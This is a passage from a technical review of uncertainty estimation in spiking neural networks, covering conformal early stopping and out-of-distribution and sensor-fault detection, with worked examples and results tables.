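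The evidence on classification for randomly firing networks and expectation propagation comes only from MNIST. Dropout and rescaling have been tested on colour photographs, but the calibration results are from images of 32 × 32 pixels. Tests on other kinds of data are beginning to appear. *Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs* (2026) applies log-loss, the Brier score and calibration error to spoken input, and *Reliable Brain Tumor Segmentation Based on Spiking Neural Networks with Efficient Training* (2026) uses spiking ensembles to estimate the uncertainty at each pixel of a tumour's outline.

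## Answering early with a guaranteed error rate

A spiking network has a provisional answer after every time step and can stop as soon as that answer seems good enough. Stopping early saves the energy that later spikes would have used. If the input arrives over time, as it does from an event camera, the answer also comes sooner.

The savings can be large. Li and colleagues cut the number of time steps by 40% on average on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, without losing accuracy. *Online Data Reduction with Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network that separates signals from noise in a particle detector and can stop at the first output spike. On simulated data, it recognised a signal after about two steps on average, and detection rates fell by a few percent. *Towards Green Wearable Computing* (2026) reports saving up to 98% of the energy that depends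 on computation in a network that recognises activities from wearable motion sensors.

Stopping early does not always shorten the wait. The speech network in *SpikCTU* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) encodes the complete recording before it starts the steps it can skip, so it saves computation on easy words but cannot answer before the user finishes speaking.

### Why a confidence threshold misses its target

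The usual rule is to stop at the first step where the softmax confidence reaches a fixed threshold. For example, if the threshold is 60% and the confidences at five successive steps are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the network stops at the fourth step. *NeuCODEX* (2025), a system that splits a spiking network between a small device and a server, uses thresholds of 90% to 95%.

A developer who wants 90% accuracy might therefore set the threshold to 90%. That would work if the network were calibrated at every step, but its confidence tends to rise over time whether or not its accuracy does. Chen and colleagues call the resulting shortfall the reliability gap:

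reliability gap = target accuracy − actual accuracy

A network that should be right 90% of the time but is right only 84% of the time has a gap of 6 percentage points. A network meets its target if the gap is zero or below. On MNIST-DVS, a dataset of moving digits, setting the threshold equal to the target left a positive gap for targets above about 70%, even though Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the true digit was among the network's top three classes.

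Developers can instead pick the lowest threshold that reaches the target accuracy on held-out labelled data. In Chen and colleagues' tests, this version of Li and colleagues' method roughly met its targets on MNIST-DVS with 100 held-out examples, but not with fewer. With a small sample, a threshold can reach the target by luck. For example, a threshold with a true accuracy of 85% has a 22% chance of getting at least 45 of 50 examples right, or 90%. Trying many thresholds makes such flukes more likely. Chen and colleagues also trained a separate small network to choose the stopping time, and it missed the 90% target too.

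### How SpikeCP works

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of a single answer. The set contains the true label with a chosen probability, called the coverage. SpikeCP, by Chen and colleagues, applies this to a spiking network that may stop at any of several time steps, called checkpoints. The developer chooses the coverage, the checkpoints and the largest set size that would still be useful. The procedure then has five steps.

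1. Collect calibration data, which are labelled inputs that the network did not train on and that come from the same source as the inputs it will meet in use.
2. Run the network on each of them and record, at every checkpoint, a score for the true label. The score measures how badly the label fits. The standard choice is log-loss, so a label with a probability of 50% scores 0.69 and one with 5% scores 3.0.
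3. Divide the permitted error rate equally among the checkpoints. Statisticians call this a Bonferroni correction. With α for the share of each checkpoint, α = (1 − coverage) / number of checkpoints.
4. At each checkpoint, sort the n calibration scores from smallest to largest. The cut-off is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. If that position is beyond the end of the list, there is no cut-off and no label can be excluded.
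5. In use, keep every label whose score is at or below the cut-off. Stop if the set is small enough. Otherwise continue to the next checkpoint, and at the last one output whatever set remains.

With 90% coverage and four checkpoints, the permitted error rate is 10%, so each checkpoint gets 2.5%. With 99 calibration examples, the cut-off's position among the sorted scores is 0.975 × 100 = 97.5, which rounds up to the 98th smallest score. With 39 examples, the position is 0.975 × 40 = 39, which is the largest score. With 38 examples, it is 0.975 × 39 = 38.025, which rounds up to 39, but there are only 38 scores. The developer therefore needs at least 39 examples before the network can exclude any label.

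Suppose that the cut-offs turn out to be 3.0 at the first checkpoint and 3.5 at the second, and that the largest useful set has three labels. A blurred digit might produce these scores:

| Label | Probability at step 20 | Score (cut-off 3.0) | Probability at step 40 | Score (cut-off 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 0.69 | 70% | 0.36 |
| 9 | 30% | 1.20 | 25% | 1.39 |
| 7 | 12% | 2.12 | 3.5% | 3.35 |
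| 1 | 6% | 2.81 | 1% | 4.61 |

The other digits share the remaining probability and score above the cut-off at both steps. At step 20 the set holds four labels, so the network continues. By step 40 it has shrunk to three labels (4, 9 and 7), and the network stops.

### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose a checkpoint has 99 calibration examples and the new input comes from the same source. Nothing distinguishes the new input from the calibration inputs, so its true label's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st (smallest) to 100th among the 100 scores. The cut-off is the 98th smallest calibration score, so it excludes the true label only if that label's score ranks 99th or 100th. This happens at most 2% of the time, within the 2.5% allowed.

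The network's output determines when it stops, so it might stop at a checkpoint where the set excludes the true label. In the worst case, the errors at the four checkpoints affect different inputs, and the total error rate is four times 2.5%, or 10%. Without the correction, each checkpoint's set could exclude the true label 10% of the time, and the total could reach 40%.

Conventional networks that can stop after any of several layers have the same problem. *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (Habib and Shihab, 2026) calibrated each exit of such networks separately for 90% coverage. When the networks then selected the exit, average coverage across eight combinations of language task and model dropped to 81.4%.

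Coverage remains at least 90% however good the network is and whether or not its confidence is calibrated. A poor network gives many true labels high scores, which raises the cut-offs, enlarges the sets and makes the network stop later.

### Results on three datasets

In 2023 Chen and colleagues tested SpikeCP on MNIST-DVS, CIFAR-10 and DVS128 Gesture, which contains event-camera recordings of people making one of 11 gestures in three kinds of lighting. Every input lasted 80 time steps, and the CIFAR-10 network received the same photograph at every step. In the standard set-up, the network could stop after 20, 40, 60 or 80 steps, once its prediction set held at most three labels. The results are averages over 50 random draws of calibration data.

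SpikeCP met its coverage target on all three datasets, while the confidence-threshold method fell short on DVS128 Gesture and CIFAR-10 even after tuning on 50 labelled examples. The comparison slightly favours SpikeCP because the threshold method always had to output exactly three classes, whereas SpikeCP can output more than three if it has not stopped before the last checkpoint.

On MNIST-DVS, Chen and colleagues also measured the guarantee's trade-offs. More calibration data gave smaller sets, earlier stops and fewer spikes. Allowing larger sets also saved time and spikes but made the answers less specific. Adding checkpoints gave the network more chances to stop early but made the sets larger, because each checkpoint then had a smaller share of the permitted error.

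The tests on gestures and photographs used only 50 calibration examples. With four checkpoints and 90% coverage, the cut-off is the largest of the 50 scores, so a single mislabelled recording could raise it and enlarge every later prediction set. With six checkpoints, 50 examples would be too few to set a cut-off.

At run time, SpikeCP adds only counting and comparing. The standard score uses a softmax, which is awkward to compute on a neuromorphic chip, so Chen and colleagues also tried a local score. This score is the number of elapsed time steps minus the neuron's spike count, and each output neuron can compare it with the cut-off on its own. The guarantee still held, but the prediction sets were larger and the network stopped later.

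All these experiments ran on a graphics processor, and the energy figures are spike counts. On a real chip, the calibration scores should come from that chip. The Swedish drone detector behaved differently on its chip than in simulation, and cut-offs set in simulation would not guarantee the error rate on such a chip.

### Losing less to the correction

The Bonferroni correction allows for the worst case, in which errors at different checkpoints never coincide. In practice, a hard input often causes errors at several checkpoints, so the sets are larger than necessary.

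Chen and colleagues tried a looser rule, the Simes correction, which allows error rates of 2.5%, 5%, 7.5% and 10% at the four checkpoints. It met the target on MNIST-DVS and stopped earlier. But these rates add up to 25%, and the rule guarantees 90% coverage only under conditions that are hard to verify, such as accuracy never falling as time steps are added. The researchers also trained the network with a penalty on large prediction sets, which shortened the delay and kept the guarantee. Too strong a penalty hurt accuracy and lengthened the delay again.

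Habib and Shihab avoid dividing the error rate among exits in conventional networks. They replace each label's score with the highest score it has had at any exit so far, and calibrate one cut-off for the end of the run. A label is removed permanently once its score crosses the cut-off, so the sets only shrink. Every earlier set therefore contains the final one, so stopping early cannot lower the coverage. With 24 exits, 100 classes and 100 calibration examples, the Bonferroni method returned all 100 classes every time, while this method returned 3.11 on average.

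The same argument would apply to time steps, although Habib and Shihab did not test it on a spiking network. The scores would probably need rescaling first. After a single output spike in a ten-class network, no label can score above about 2.5, so a cut-off of 4 taken from later in the run would exclude no labels. The developer would have to fit the rescaling on data kept separate from the calibration set.

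### Ensembles that agree when to stop

Another way to get smaller sets is to consult several networks. Chen, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Agreeing to Stop*, combined six spiking networks, using either separately trained networks or random draws from one Bayesian network. They merged the outputs in two ways. Confidence merging averages the softmax probabilities and then proceeds as in SpikeCP. The alternative first compares each network's scores with its own calibration scores:

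p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the label's score) / (n + 1)

A low p means the label fits worse than almost every true label in the calibration data. A single network excludes a label if p is at most α. The ensemble merges the six networks' p values into one that is between 1 and about 1.04 times the highest, so it can exclude a label only if p is low for all six networks.

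All versions met the 90% target on the same three datasets with 50 calibration examples. Bayesian draws with merged p-values stopped earliest, and larger ensembles stopped earlier than smaller ones.

However, the delay is measured in time steps, and all six networks run during each one. Even if the ensemble always stopped at the first checkpoint, it would use 6 × 20 = 120 network steps, compared with 80 for a single network that never stops early. If the networks fire at similar rates, the ensemble answers faster but uses more energy, which is a poor trade-off on most battery-powered devices.

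### From a set to a single answer

A set of three possible gestures may be enough for a system that can ask the user to repeat the gesture. For a drone detector with two classes, the set "drone or no drone" is always correct but useless because it includes both classes. Such a device should act only when the set contains a single label, and the developer has to decide what it does if that never happens.

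Song, Yu and colleagues applied this approach to a radio receiver in *Conformal Decode-or-Erase* (2026). Their spiking network reads a short packet symbol by symbol and accepts a message once it is the only one left in the set of candidates. If several messages remain at the deadline, the receiver discards the packet and requests it again. The receiver can accept a wrong message only if the true one has dropped out of the set, so the conformal guarantee also limits the rate of undetected errors.

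In simulations at a medium noise level, with 16 possible messages, 2,000 calibration packets and a 5% error limit, the receiver output a wrong message for 1.2% of packets. It took 48% less time than the same network reading whole packets, which had an error rate of about 4%. A SpikeCP-style receiver, which stopped based on set size and didn't discard packets, had an error rate of 7.9%. A conventional network reading whole packets made almost no errors, but it used about five times as much energy as the spiking network without early stopping, according to an estimate based on operation counts.

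The receiver keeps its error rate low by discarding packets. With eight checkpoints and a 10% error limit, it discarded 53% of them. Giving later checkpoints a larger share of the permitted error reduced this to 46%. The limit applies to all packets, including discarded ones, so with 46% discarded, up to 18.5% of the accepted messages could be wrong, although the measured rate was about 2%.

*Active Spiking Perception* (Jain, Pawa and colleagues, 2026) directly limits the error rate among accepted answers. Its network identifies three-dimensional objects from one chunk of points at a time and stops when the gap between its two highest probabilities reaches a threshold. For any fixed threshold, each calibration example has one stopping point and one answer, which is right or wrong. The developer can therefore estimate the error rate of the whole procedure without dividing it among checkpoints,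 and choose a threshold that keeps a cautious upper estimate of that rate below the target.

With 16 chunks per object, the network processed 6.8 on average and was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 91.0% when it processed all 16. The guarantee requires that raising the threshold never raises the error rate, which Jain and colleagues checked on their calibration data but could not prove. Their proof also uses a binomial bound, which requires independent calibration examples, but they state a weaker requirement.

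### What the average hides

A coverage of 90% is an average over inputs, so coverage can still be poor in dim light, just as a model with a low average calibration error can be overconfident at night. Coverage can be even worse for rare classes. If only one recording in a hundred contains a drone, a detector that never finds one still has a coverage of 99%.

To handle rare classes, compute separate cut-offs for each label from that label's calibration examples. *ConformalHDC* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to brain signals, notes that this gives a stronger guarantee but can require larger sets. Separate cut-offs also need more data. With four checkpoints and 90% coverage, each label needs 39 examples, so the 11 gestures of DVS128 Gesture need 429, but its whole test set has only 288 recordings. For the power station, collecting 39 drone recordings is feasible and well worth doing.

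*Conformal Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) points out that no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual input without unrealistic assumptions. It adds that scores based only on a label's probability, like the standard one in SpikeCP, give small prediction sets, but for hard examples those sets contain the correct label too rarely.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, but an operator has only one. Habib and Shihab tested conventional networks with a 90% coverage target. When they calibrated on 100 examples, coverage had a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points, and the worst calibration set gave 84.1%. With 1,500 examples, the standard deviation was 0.6 points and the worst set gave 88.8%. This variation comes from the calibration sample, so spiking networks will show it too.

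### When use differs from calibration

The argument about ranks fails if new inputs differ from the calibration data. If a summer sky raised the chance of excluding the true label from 2% to 15% at every checkpoint, coverage could fall as low as 40%. The prediction sets might stay small, so the operator would see no warning. Calibrating on similar recordings causes a related problem, because 99 clips from one drone flight are weak evidence about the next flight.

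Weighted conformal prediction, for example, relaxes the assumption by giving calibration examples unequal weights. If 20% of the calibration recordings are sunny but 50% of those in use will be, each sunny one counts 2.5 times and each cloudy one 0.625 times. This works if the mix of inputs is all that has changed and the developer knows by how much. It can't help if all the calibration recordings come from one overcast day, as in the Swedish case, because there are no sunny ones to weight.

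With separate cut-offs for sunny and cloudy skies, the guarantee holds for any mix of the two, provided that the device can tell them apart and the distribution of scores under each kind of sky does not change. If conditions drift gradually, developers can give recent examples more weight. Coverage may still fall below the target by an amount that depends on the drift, which developers rarely know.

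None of the four spiking methods described here includes such a correction. Adding one would not require retraining, because conformal prediction uses only the network's scores. How well it would work on a spiking network is an open question.

The simplest safeguard is to collect new calibration data regularly, as Chen and colleagues suggest. A radio receiver can get labels with little effort from packets that pass a checksum, although packets too noisy to decode would be missing from the calibration data. For a drone detector, someone has to fly drones in each season to collect the data.

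## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection can warn when new inputs stop resembling the calibration data, which conformal prediction does not do. The detector scores how unfamiliar each input looks and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

### Measuring a detector

At a given threshold, a detector's detection rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that raise an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that do. Suppose four familiar inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 5, and four unfamiliar ones score 4, 6, 7 and 8. A threshold of 3.5 gives a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 5.5 lowers the false-alarm rate to 0%, but the detector then misses the unfamiliar input that scored 4, so the detection rate falls to 75%.

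AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", summarizes detection performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. In the example, the unfamiliar input scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.94. Perfect separation gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. A value far below 0.5 means the score is informative but tends to be higher for familiar inputs.

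AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but an operator has to choose one threshold, and a detector with a high AUROC can still have high error rates at that threshold. Many papers therefore also report FPR95, whose meaning depends on which class is treated as positive. Martinez Seras and colleagues treat familiar inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when 95% of familiar inputs are accepted. If unfamiliar inputs are positive, FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when 95% of unfamiliar inputs are detected.

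### Why detectors for conventional networks fit badly

The basic method for conventional networks treats a low softmax confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar input. ODIN, a refinement, adds temperature scaling and also changes each input slightly, following the slope of the network's output. Both steps should widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The energy score uses only the sum in the denominator of softmax:

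energy = −log(sum over all classes of e^score)

Large output scores give a low energy, which counts as familiar.

All three methods need class scores, which in a spiking network can keep growing over time even for an unfamiliar image. The methods are also hard to apply to object detectors, which output a list of boxes instead of one set of class scores for the whole image.

ODIN also needs a gradient to adjust the input. A fully spiking network can only approximate this gradient, and computing it for every input would use up scarce power.

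Nearest-neighbour methods do not need gradients because they compare each input with stored training examples, but their memory use grows with the training set. *MorphSNN* (2026) describes this memory use as prohibitive for neuromorphic devices. It presents a spiking network whose connections adapt to the input, with a detector that compares the pathways activated by each input to learned prototypes. On event-camera data, the detector reached an AUROC above 0.992, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for softmax and energy scores.

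### Typical spike counts

In 2022, Martinez Seras and colleagues built the first detector designed for spiking networks. They started from the observation that each hidden neuron tends to fire about equally often for inputs of the same class.

To set up the detector, developers run 1,000 training examples of each class through the trained network and count the spikes of every neuron in the last hidden layer. Within each class, they group examples with similar spike counts and take the median of each group as a typical pattern. A class can have several patterns, such as one for sevens with a crossbar and one for sevens without.

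In use, the network first predicts a class. The detector then compares the input's spike counts, q, with each typical pattern, a, of that class:

score = smallest value, over the patterns of the class, of the sum over all neurons of |q − a|

Suppose a network has three hidden neurons, and the class "7" has the patterns (8, 1, 0) and (6, 3, 1). An input with counts (7, 1, 1) differs from them by 2 and 3, so its score is the smaller difference, 2. An input with counts (2, 5, 4) differs by 14 and 9, so its score is 9. A threshold of 5 would flag only the second input. Developers set a separate threshold for each class, using another 1,000 training examples, so that a chosen share of them passes.

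The detector needs no gradients and stores only a few patterns per class. It reads the last hidden layer because that layer has few neurons and responds to general features. The output layer would be less suitable because it can only sort inputs into the known classes.

The published version of this work, *A novel Out-of-Distribution detection approach for Spiking Neural Networks* (Martinez-Seras, Del Ser and colleagues, 2023), compares the detector with the three borrowed methods. The table gives the AUROC for a fully connected spiking network trained on MNIST handwritten digits.

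| Unfamiliar images | Spike counts | Softmax | ODIN | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters from computer fonts | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Japanese characters | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Clothes | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Handwritten Latin letters | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Omniglot (characters from 50 alphabets) | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With a threshold that let 95% of the digits pass, the spike-count detector caught 97% of the font letters but only 11% of the Omniglot characters. ODIN caught 75% of the Omniglot characters. Much of this pattern may arise because the spike-count detector partly measures brightness. Under a rate code, solid font letters cause more spikes than handwritten digits because they light up more pixels, while thin Omniglot strokes cause few. That would also explain why the energy score ranks font letters as more familiar than real digits.

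Across four greyscale training sets, the spike-count detector had the highest AUROC in 13 of 24 pairings with fully connected networks and in 16 of 24 with convolutional ones. Martinez-Seras and colleagues chose the best temperature for ODIN separately for each pairing, which gave it an advantage it could not have in real use. They also weakened it by leaving out its changes to the input. This reduced ODIN to softmax with a temperature, so it matched ordinary softmax whenever the best temperature was 1.

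The advantage disappeared on colour images. The spike-count detector came first in 10 of 20 pairings, and its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.88 for a network trained on CIFAR-10. That network classified only about 65% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so its hidden layers probably held little information the detector could use. But spike counts and output scores fail on different inputs, so they are worth combining. Raising an alarm only when both the spike-count detector and ODIN flagged an input almost always worked better than the energy score, the best single method on average.

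Event-camera data gave the best results. A network trained on event recordings of digits distinguished them from recordings of gestures, lip movements and objects with an AUROC of at least 0.99, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for the other methods. But these types of recording look nothing alike, and the number of events alone may be enough to tell them apart. A detector that can tell gestures from digits might still fail to tell a bird from a drone against the same sky, as the power station's detector must.

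### Showing what triggered the alarm

An alarm is more useful if the operator can see its cause. Martinez Seras and colleagues therefore produce an attribution map, which highlights the parts of the input that made it look unfamiliar. They roughly reconstruct the input by sending the hidden layer's spike counts backwards through the connection weights and setting negative results to zero. They then do the same with the closest typical pattern. The map is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the two reconstructions.

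To test it, they added small squares or zigzag lines to MNIST digits. The maps mostly highlighted these additions, but also an unusually long stroke on a normal 5. This is reasonable, since few fives in the training data reach so close to the edge. No standard measure exists for the quality of such maps, so the evidence consists of selected examples.

The maps depend on the predicted class. A zigzag line made the network classify one 4 as a 9, and the map highlighted places where a typical 9 would have ink. An operator could mistake those highlights for damage to the image. The maps also become noisier as the network gets deeper, and convolutional layers make them blurrier because their small feature maps have to be enlarged to the size of the image. If the detector misses an unfamiliar input, the map for that input may also show nothing unusual.

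### Training that separates the familiar from the unfamiliar

Terres-Escudero, Del Ser and colleagues (2024), in *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, changed the training method to Forward-Forward, in which every image enters the network together with a code for a label. Each layer learns separately to be active when the label is right and quiet when it is wrong. To classify an image, the network tries every label and picks the one that causes the most activity. Unfamiliar images tend to cause little activity with any label.

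The detector measures how far the network's activity for a new input is from the nearest stored activity for a training image. Measuring the distance to a class's centre instead can fail when the class forms two separate groups, because the centre then lies in the empty space between them, where an unfamiliar input could look typical. Using the nearest example avoids this problem, but a nearly silent response can be closer to a stored example than familiar inputs are to each other. For one pairing, of Japanese characters with clothes, this lowered the AUROC to 0.33, and a correction for near-silent inputs raised it to 0.77.

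Over 20 greyscale pairings, the average AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.84 for the spike-count detector and 0.81 for ODIN. Terres-Escudero and colleagues took the two comparison figures from the earlier work, whose networks differed in size and training, so the choice of detector may explain only part of the gap.

The comparison with a conventional network is more informative, because both versions had two layers of 1,400 neurons and the same kind of training. The conventional version averaged 0.93, less than 0.01 above the spiking one. Using spikes lowered classification accuracy on MNIST from 97.8% to 93.0% but hardly affected detection of unfamiliar images.

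Memory is the main obstacle to using this detector on a small device. Running each of 1,024 stored images once with each of ten labels yields 10,240 activity patterns, each covering 1,400 neurons. After the detector discards a fifth of these patterns, the rest occupy about 11 megabytes at one byte per spike count. The method also has difficulty with photographs, which required adding a conventional network, ResNet18, in front of the spiking layers. With ResNet18, the average AUROC on colour images was 0.84.

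### Six ways to damage an event camera's output

All these tests measure whether a detector flags the wrong kind of picture, but in use the camera itself may also fail. *VMEM-φ* (Rana, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Gen1-C, a test set for camera failure, and a detector that uses membrane potentials. A failing camera causes covariate shift, because the cars in view are still cars. The detector therefore monitors whether the sensor is working and does not look for unknown classes.

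Gen1-C is built from Gen1, a set of event-camera footage recorded from cars, with boxes marking other cars and pedestrians. Each frame covers 50 milliseconds and holds separate counts of brightening and darkening events for each of ten 5-millisecond intervals. A program then damages the counts in one of six ways, at one of five levels of severity.

| Fault | What happens at the highest severity | Possible real cause |
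|---|---|---|
| Hot pixels | 300 fixed pixels report 200 extra events per interval | Defective circuits, leakage current |
| Event flood | 25 short bursts each fill a quarter of the image with events | Interference, flickering light |
| Temporal jitter | Events move by up to eight intervals, and some are lost | Clock drift, noisy timestamps |
| Event-rate shift | All counts fall to 20% or rise to 250% | Wrong sensor settings |
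| Polarity flip | Brightening and darkening change places in half of the frames | Errors in the sign of events |
| Spatial dropout | Three rectangles, each a fifth of the image's height and width, go blank | Dead pixels, a blocked view |

In the system under test, a spiking front end with four layers processes the events, and a conventional network then draws boxes around the objects. The system's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects how many objects it finds and how well its boxes fit, was about 0.36 on clean recordings. Of the six faults, event floods lowered the score the most, from 0.341 to 0.003, so the system found practically nothing. Polarity flips lowered it the least, from 0.358 to 0.344, or about 4%.

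### Reading the membrane potential

Inputs too weak to cause a spike all give a spike count of zero, but they can produce different membrane potentials. In the example neuron with a decay of 0.5, constant inputs of 0.4 and 0.5 cause no spikes, but the potential approaches 0.8 for the first and 1.0 for the second. The network already computes these potentials, so a monitor can read them without running the network again.

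The front end has 704 channels, each a group of neurons that respond to the same feature at different places in the image. At each place, Rana and colleagues compute the mean, variance and kurtosis of the potential over the ten intervals of a frame. Kurtosis is high when a few extreme values cause most of the variation. They then average each statistic over the image, which gives three numbers per channel, or 2,112 in total.

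Averages over the image cannot show where something happened, so a second set of 1,488 numbers describes the spatial pattern. One of its measures is the participation ratio. With v for the variance at each of D places:

participation ratio = (sum of v)² / (D · sum of v²)

If four places each have a variance of 1, the ratio is 16 / (4 · 4) = 1, so the activity is evenly spread. If the variances are 4, 0, 0 and 0, the ratio is 16 / (4 · 16) = 0.25, so all the activity is in one place. Other measures detect patches where the response is unusually flat and track whether they stay in the same place from frame to frame. A dead part of the sensor causes a lasting flat patch, while an empty road can cause a brief one.

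The detector turns these numbers into three scores, which Rana and colleagues call branches.

The residual branch learns the 64 main directions in which the averaged statistics vary on clean recordings. It removes those directions from each new frame and measures the remainder. For example, if two channels always rise and fall together on clean recordings, a frame in which only one rises leaves a large remainder, even if neither value is extreme.

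The deep-layer branch uses only the last of the four layers. It measures how far that layer's statistics are from their average on clean inputs, accounting for how much they normally vary and how they vary together. The branch treats both unusually large and unusually small distances as suspicious, because a sensor that reports too few events can make the network's response closer to average than its response to an ordinary frame.

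The spatial branch covers the spread of activity and the lasting flat patches.

The method then rescales each branch's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean frames, and takes the highest of the three as the final score. If a dead region gives branch scores of 0.4, 1.1 and 6.0, the final score is 6.0, whereas the average would be only 2.5.

Removing the spatial branch lowers the AUROC for detecting spatial dropout from 0.987 to 0.478, which is no better than chance. Removing the deep-layer branch, however, changes no result by more than 0.001, so a developer with limited computing power could probably leave it out.

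Fitting the detector requires only clean recordings, which helps because nobody can collect examples of every future fault. However, Rana and colleagues knew the six faults when they chose the statistics. For example, a measure of lasting flat patches suits spatial dropout very well, but the chosen statistics might not include one that suits an unforeseen fault as well.

### How well it catches each fault

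A decision can use a single frame or the average score of 64 consecutive frames, which cover 3.2 seconds. The table gives the AUROC at the highest severity. The last column shows the best of six rival detectors for each fault, all scored on single frames. Rana and colleagues adapted these rivals to the same spiking layers and fitted them on the same clean data.

| Fault | One frame | 64 frames | Best rival, one frame |
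|---|---|---|---|
| Hot pixels | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.974 |
| Spatial dropout | 0.963 | 0.987 | 0.509 |
| Event-rate shift | 0.931 | 0.955 | 0.703 |
| Temporal jitter | 0.863 | 0.886 | 0.605 |
| Event flood | 0.551 | 0.892 | 0.539 |
| Polarity flip | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.525 |

The single-frame AUROC averaged 0.809 over the six faults, against 0.624 for the best single competing method. A nearest-neighbour search on spike counts reached only 0.529. For event-rate shifts its AUROC was 0.341, so it tended to rank damaged frames as more familiar than clean ones. The deep-layer branch guards against this error by treating unusually small distances as suspicious.

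The low single-frame score for event floods probably comes from how the test labels frames rather than from missed floods. A recording has about 1,136 frames on average, and 25 bursts of five frames each can affect at most 125 of them, or 11%. The test counts every frame of a flooded recording as damaged, although the other 89% are identical to clean frames. Even a perfect detector could then score only about 0.5 + 0.11/2 = 0.555, and the measured value is 0.551. If the bursts fall at random, about 79% of the 3.2-second windows contain part of one. With a threshold that gives few false alarms, the detector flags 78.8% of the windows, so it seems to catch nearly every flood.

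This makes the object detector's collapse harder to explain, because about nine in ten frames were intact. The flooded frames may have produced enough confident false boxes to outnumber the correct ones, or the flood may have left charge in the neurons that disrupted the processing of later frames.

Milder faults are harder to detect. At the lowest severity, the 64-frame AUROC is still 1.000 for hot pixels and 0.800 for spatial dropout, but it is 0.692 for temporal jitter and 0.519 for event-rate shifts, which change event counts by only 20%. Longer observation helps with some faults, such as severe jitter, where the AUROC rises from 0.886 with 64 frames to 0.964 with the whole recording.

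### Why polarity flips go unnoticed

Polarity flips also leave half of the frames unchanged, so a perfect single-frame detector would score 0.75. The measured score, 0.545, is far below that, and using a whole recording raises it only to 0.593.

The flips do affect the network. In a small test on frames from one recording, swapping brightening and darkening changed the membrane potentials by 21% in the first layer and 63% in the last, relative to their original size. But some potentials rise while others fall, so averaging cancels much of the change. If a channel's mean response rises by 0.3 at one place and falls by 0.3 at another, its average over the image stays the same. In the last layer, only about 20% of the change in the means and 7% of the change in kurtosis remained after averaging.

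Rana and colleagues also constructed an input for which a flip changes the potentials in every layer by at least 44% but leaves the statistics practically identical. No threshold or combination of branches could detect such a flip, so the detector would need statistics that preserve the order or the sign of events.

Missing this fault matters little in this test, because the object detector lost only 4% of its score. A network that relied more on the difference between brightening and darkening could lose much more, and the monitor might still miss the fault.

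### False alarms per hour

An hour contains 1,125 windows of 3.2 seconds, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce frequent false alarms. The table shows how many to expect in continuous use at four thresholds, along with the detection rate for each severe fault. The detector caught hot pixels every time at all four thresholds.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per hour | Spatial dropout | Rate shift | Flood | Jitter | Polarity flip |
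|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.6% | 164 | 100% | 89.3% | 81.2% | 71.3% | 21.6% |
| 9.9% | 111 | 100% | 87.9% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 16.8% |
| 2.8% | 32 | 100% | 85.1% | 78.8% | 55.1% | 9.2% |
| 0.5% | 6 | 0.8% | 34.9% | 78.3% | 38.9% | 3.4% |

At a rate of 2.8%, the system raises a false alarm about every two minutes. If a real fault occurred once in 100 hours of driving, there would be more than 3,000 false alarms for each real fault, and a driver would soon ignore the alarms. The stricter threshold reduces false alarms to about six an hour, but the detector then misses almost every case of spatial dropout, even though the AUROC for that fault is 0.987.

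The spatial branch's scoring method probably explains this sudden drop in detection. Its score for flat patches is a percentile among clean frames, which cannot exceed 100% however large the dead region is. Windows with dropout therefore score just below a ceiling, and moving the threshold from below that ceiling to above it reduces detection from all of these windows to almost none. A score without a ceiling might avoid the problem, but Rana and colleagues did not test one.

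Another option is to keep the looser threshold and require two alarms in a row. This would leave about one false alarm an hour if false alarms were independent, because 2.8% of 2.8% is 0.08%. The real number would probably be higher, since an unusual stretch of road can fill several windows. The wait would also double to 6.4 seconds. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 44 metres during a single window, so the method suits lasting damage better than sudden failures. The tolerable number of false alarms also depends on whether an alarm leads to, for instance, a service reminder, an emergency stop or an adaptation of the network.

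The 0.5% figure is uncertain because it corresponds to about eight false alarms in the roughly 1,600 clean windows of the test recordings. Anyone planning to use such a threshold should measure its false-alarm rate on many more hours of clean driving, recorded where the system will be used.

### Other cameras and networks

Rana and colleagues repeated the test on two other systems, refitting the detector on clean data each time. One uses a similar half-conventional network and recordings from Gen4, a much higher-resolution sensor. The other uses SpikeYOLO, a fully spiking object detector that runs for only two time steps. The table gives the AUROC at the highest severity with 64 frames.

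| Fault | Main system | Gen4 camera | SpikeYOLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot pixels | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.830 |
| Spatial dropout | 0.987 | 0.789 | 0.770 |
| Event-rate shift | 0.955 | 0.840 | 0.830 |
| Temporal jitter | 0.886 | 0.650 | 0.940 |
| Event flood | 0.892 | 0.874 | 0.670 |
| Polarity flip | 0.568 | 0.503 | 0.930 |

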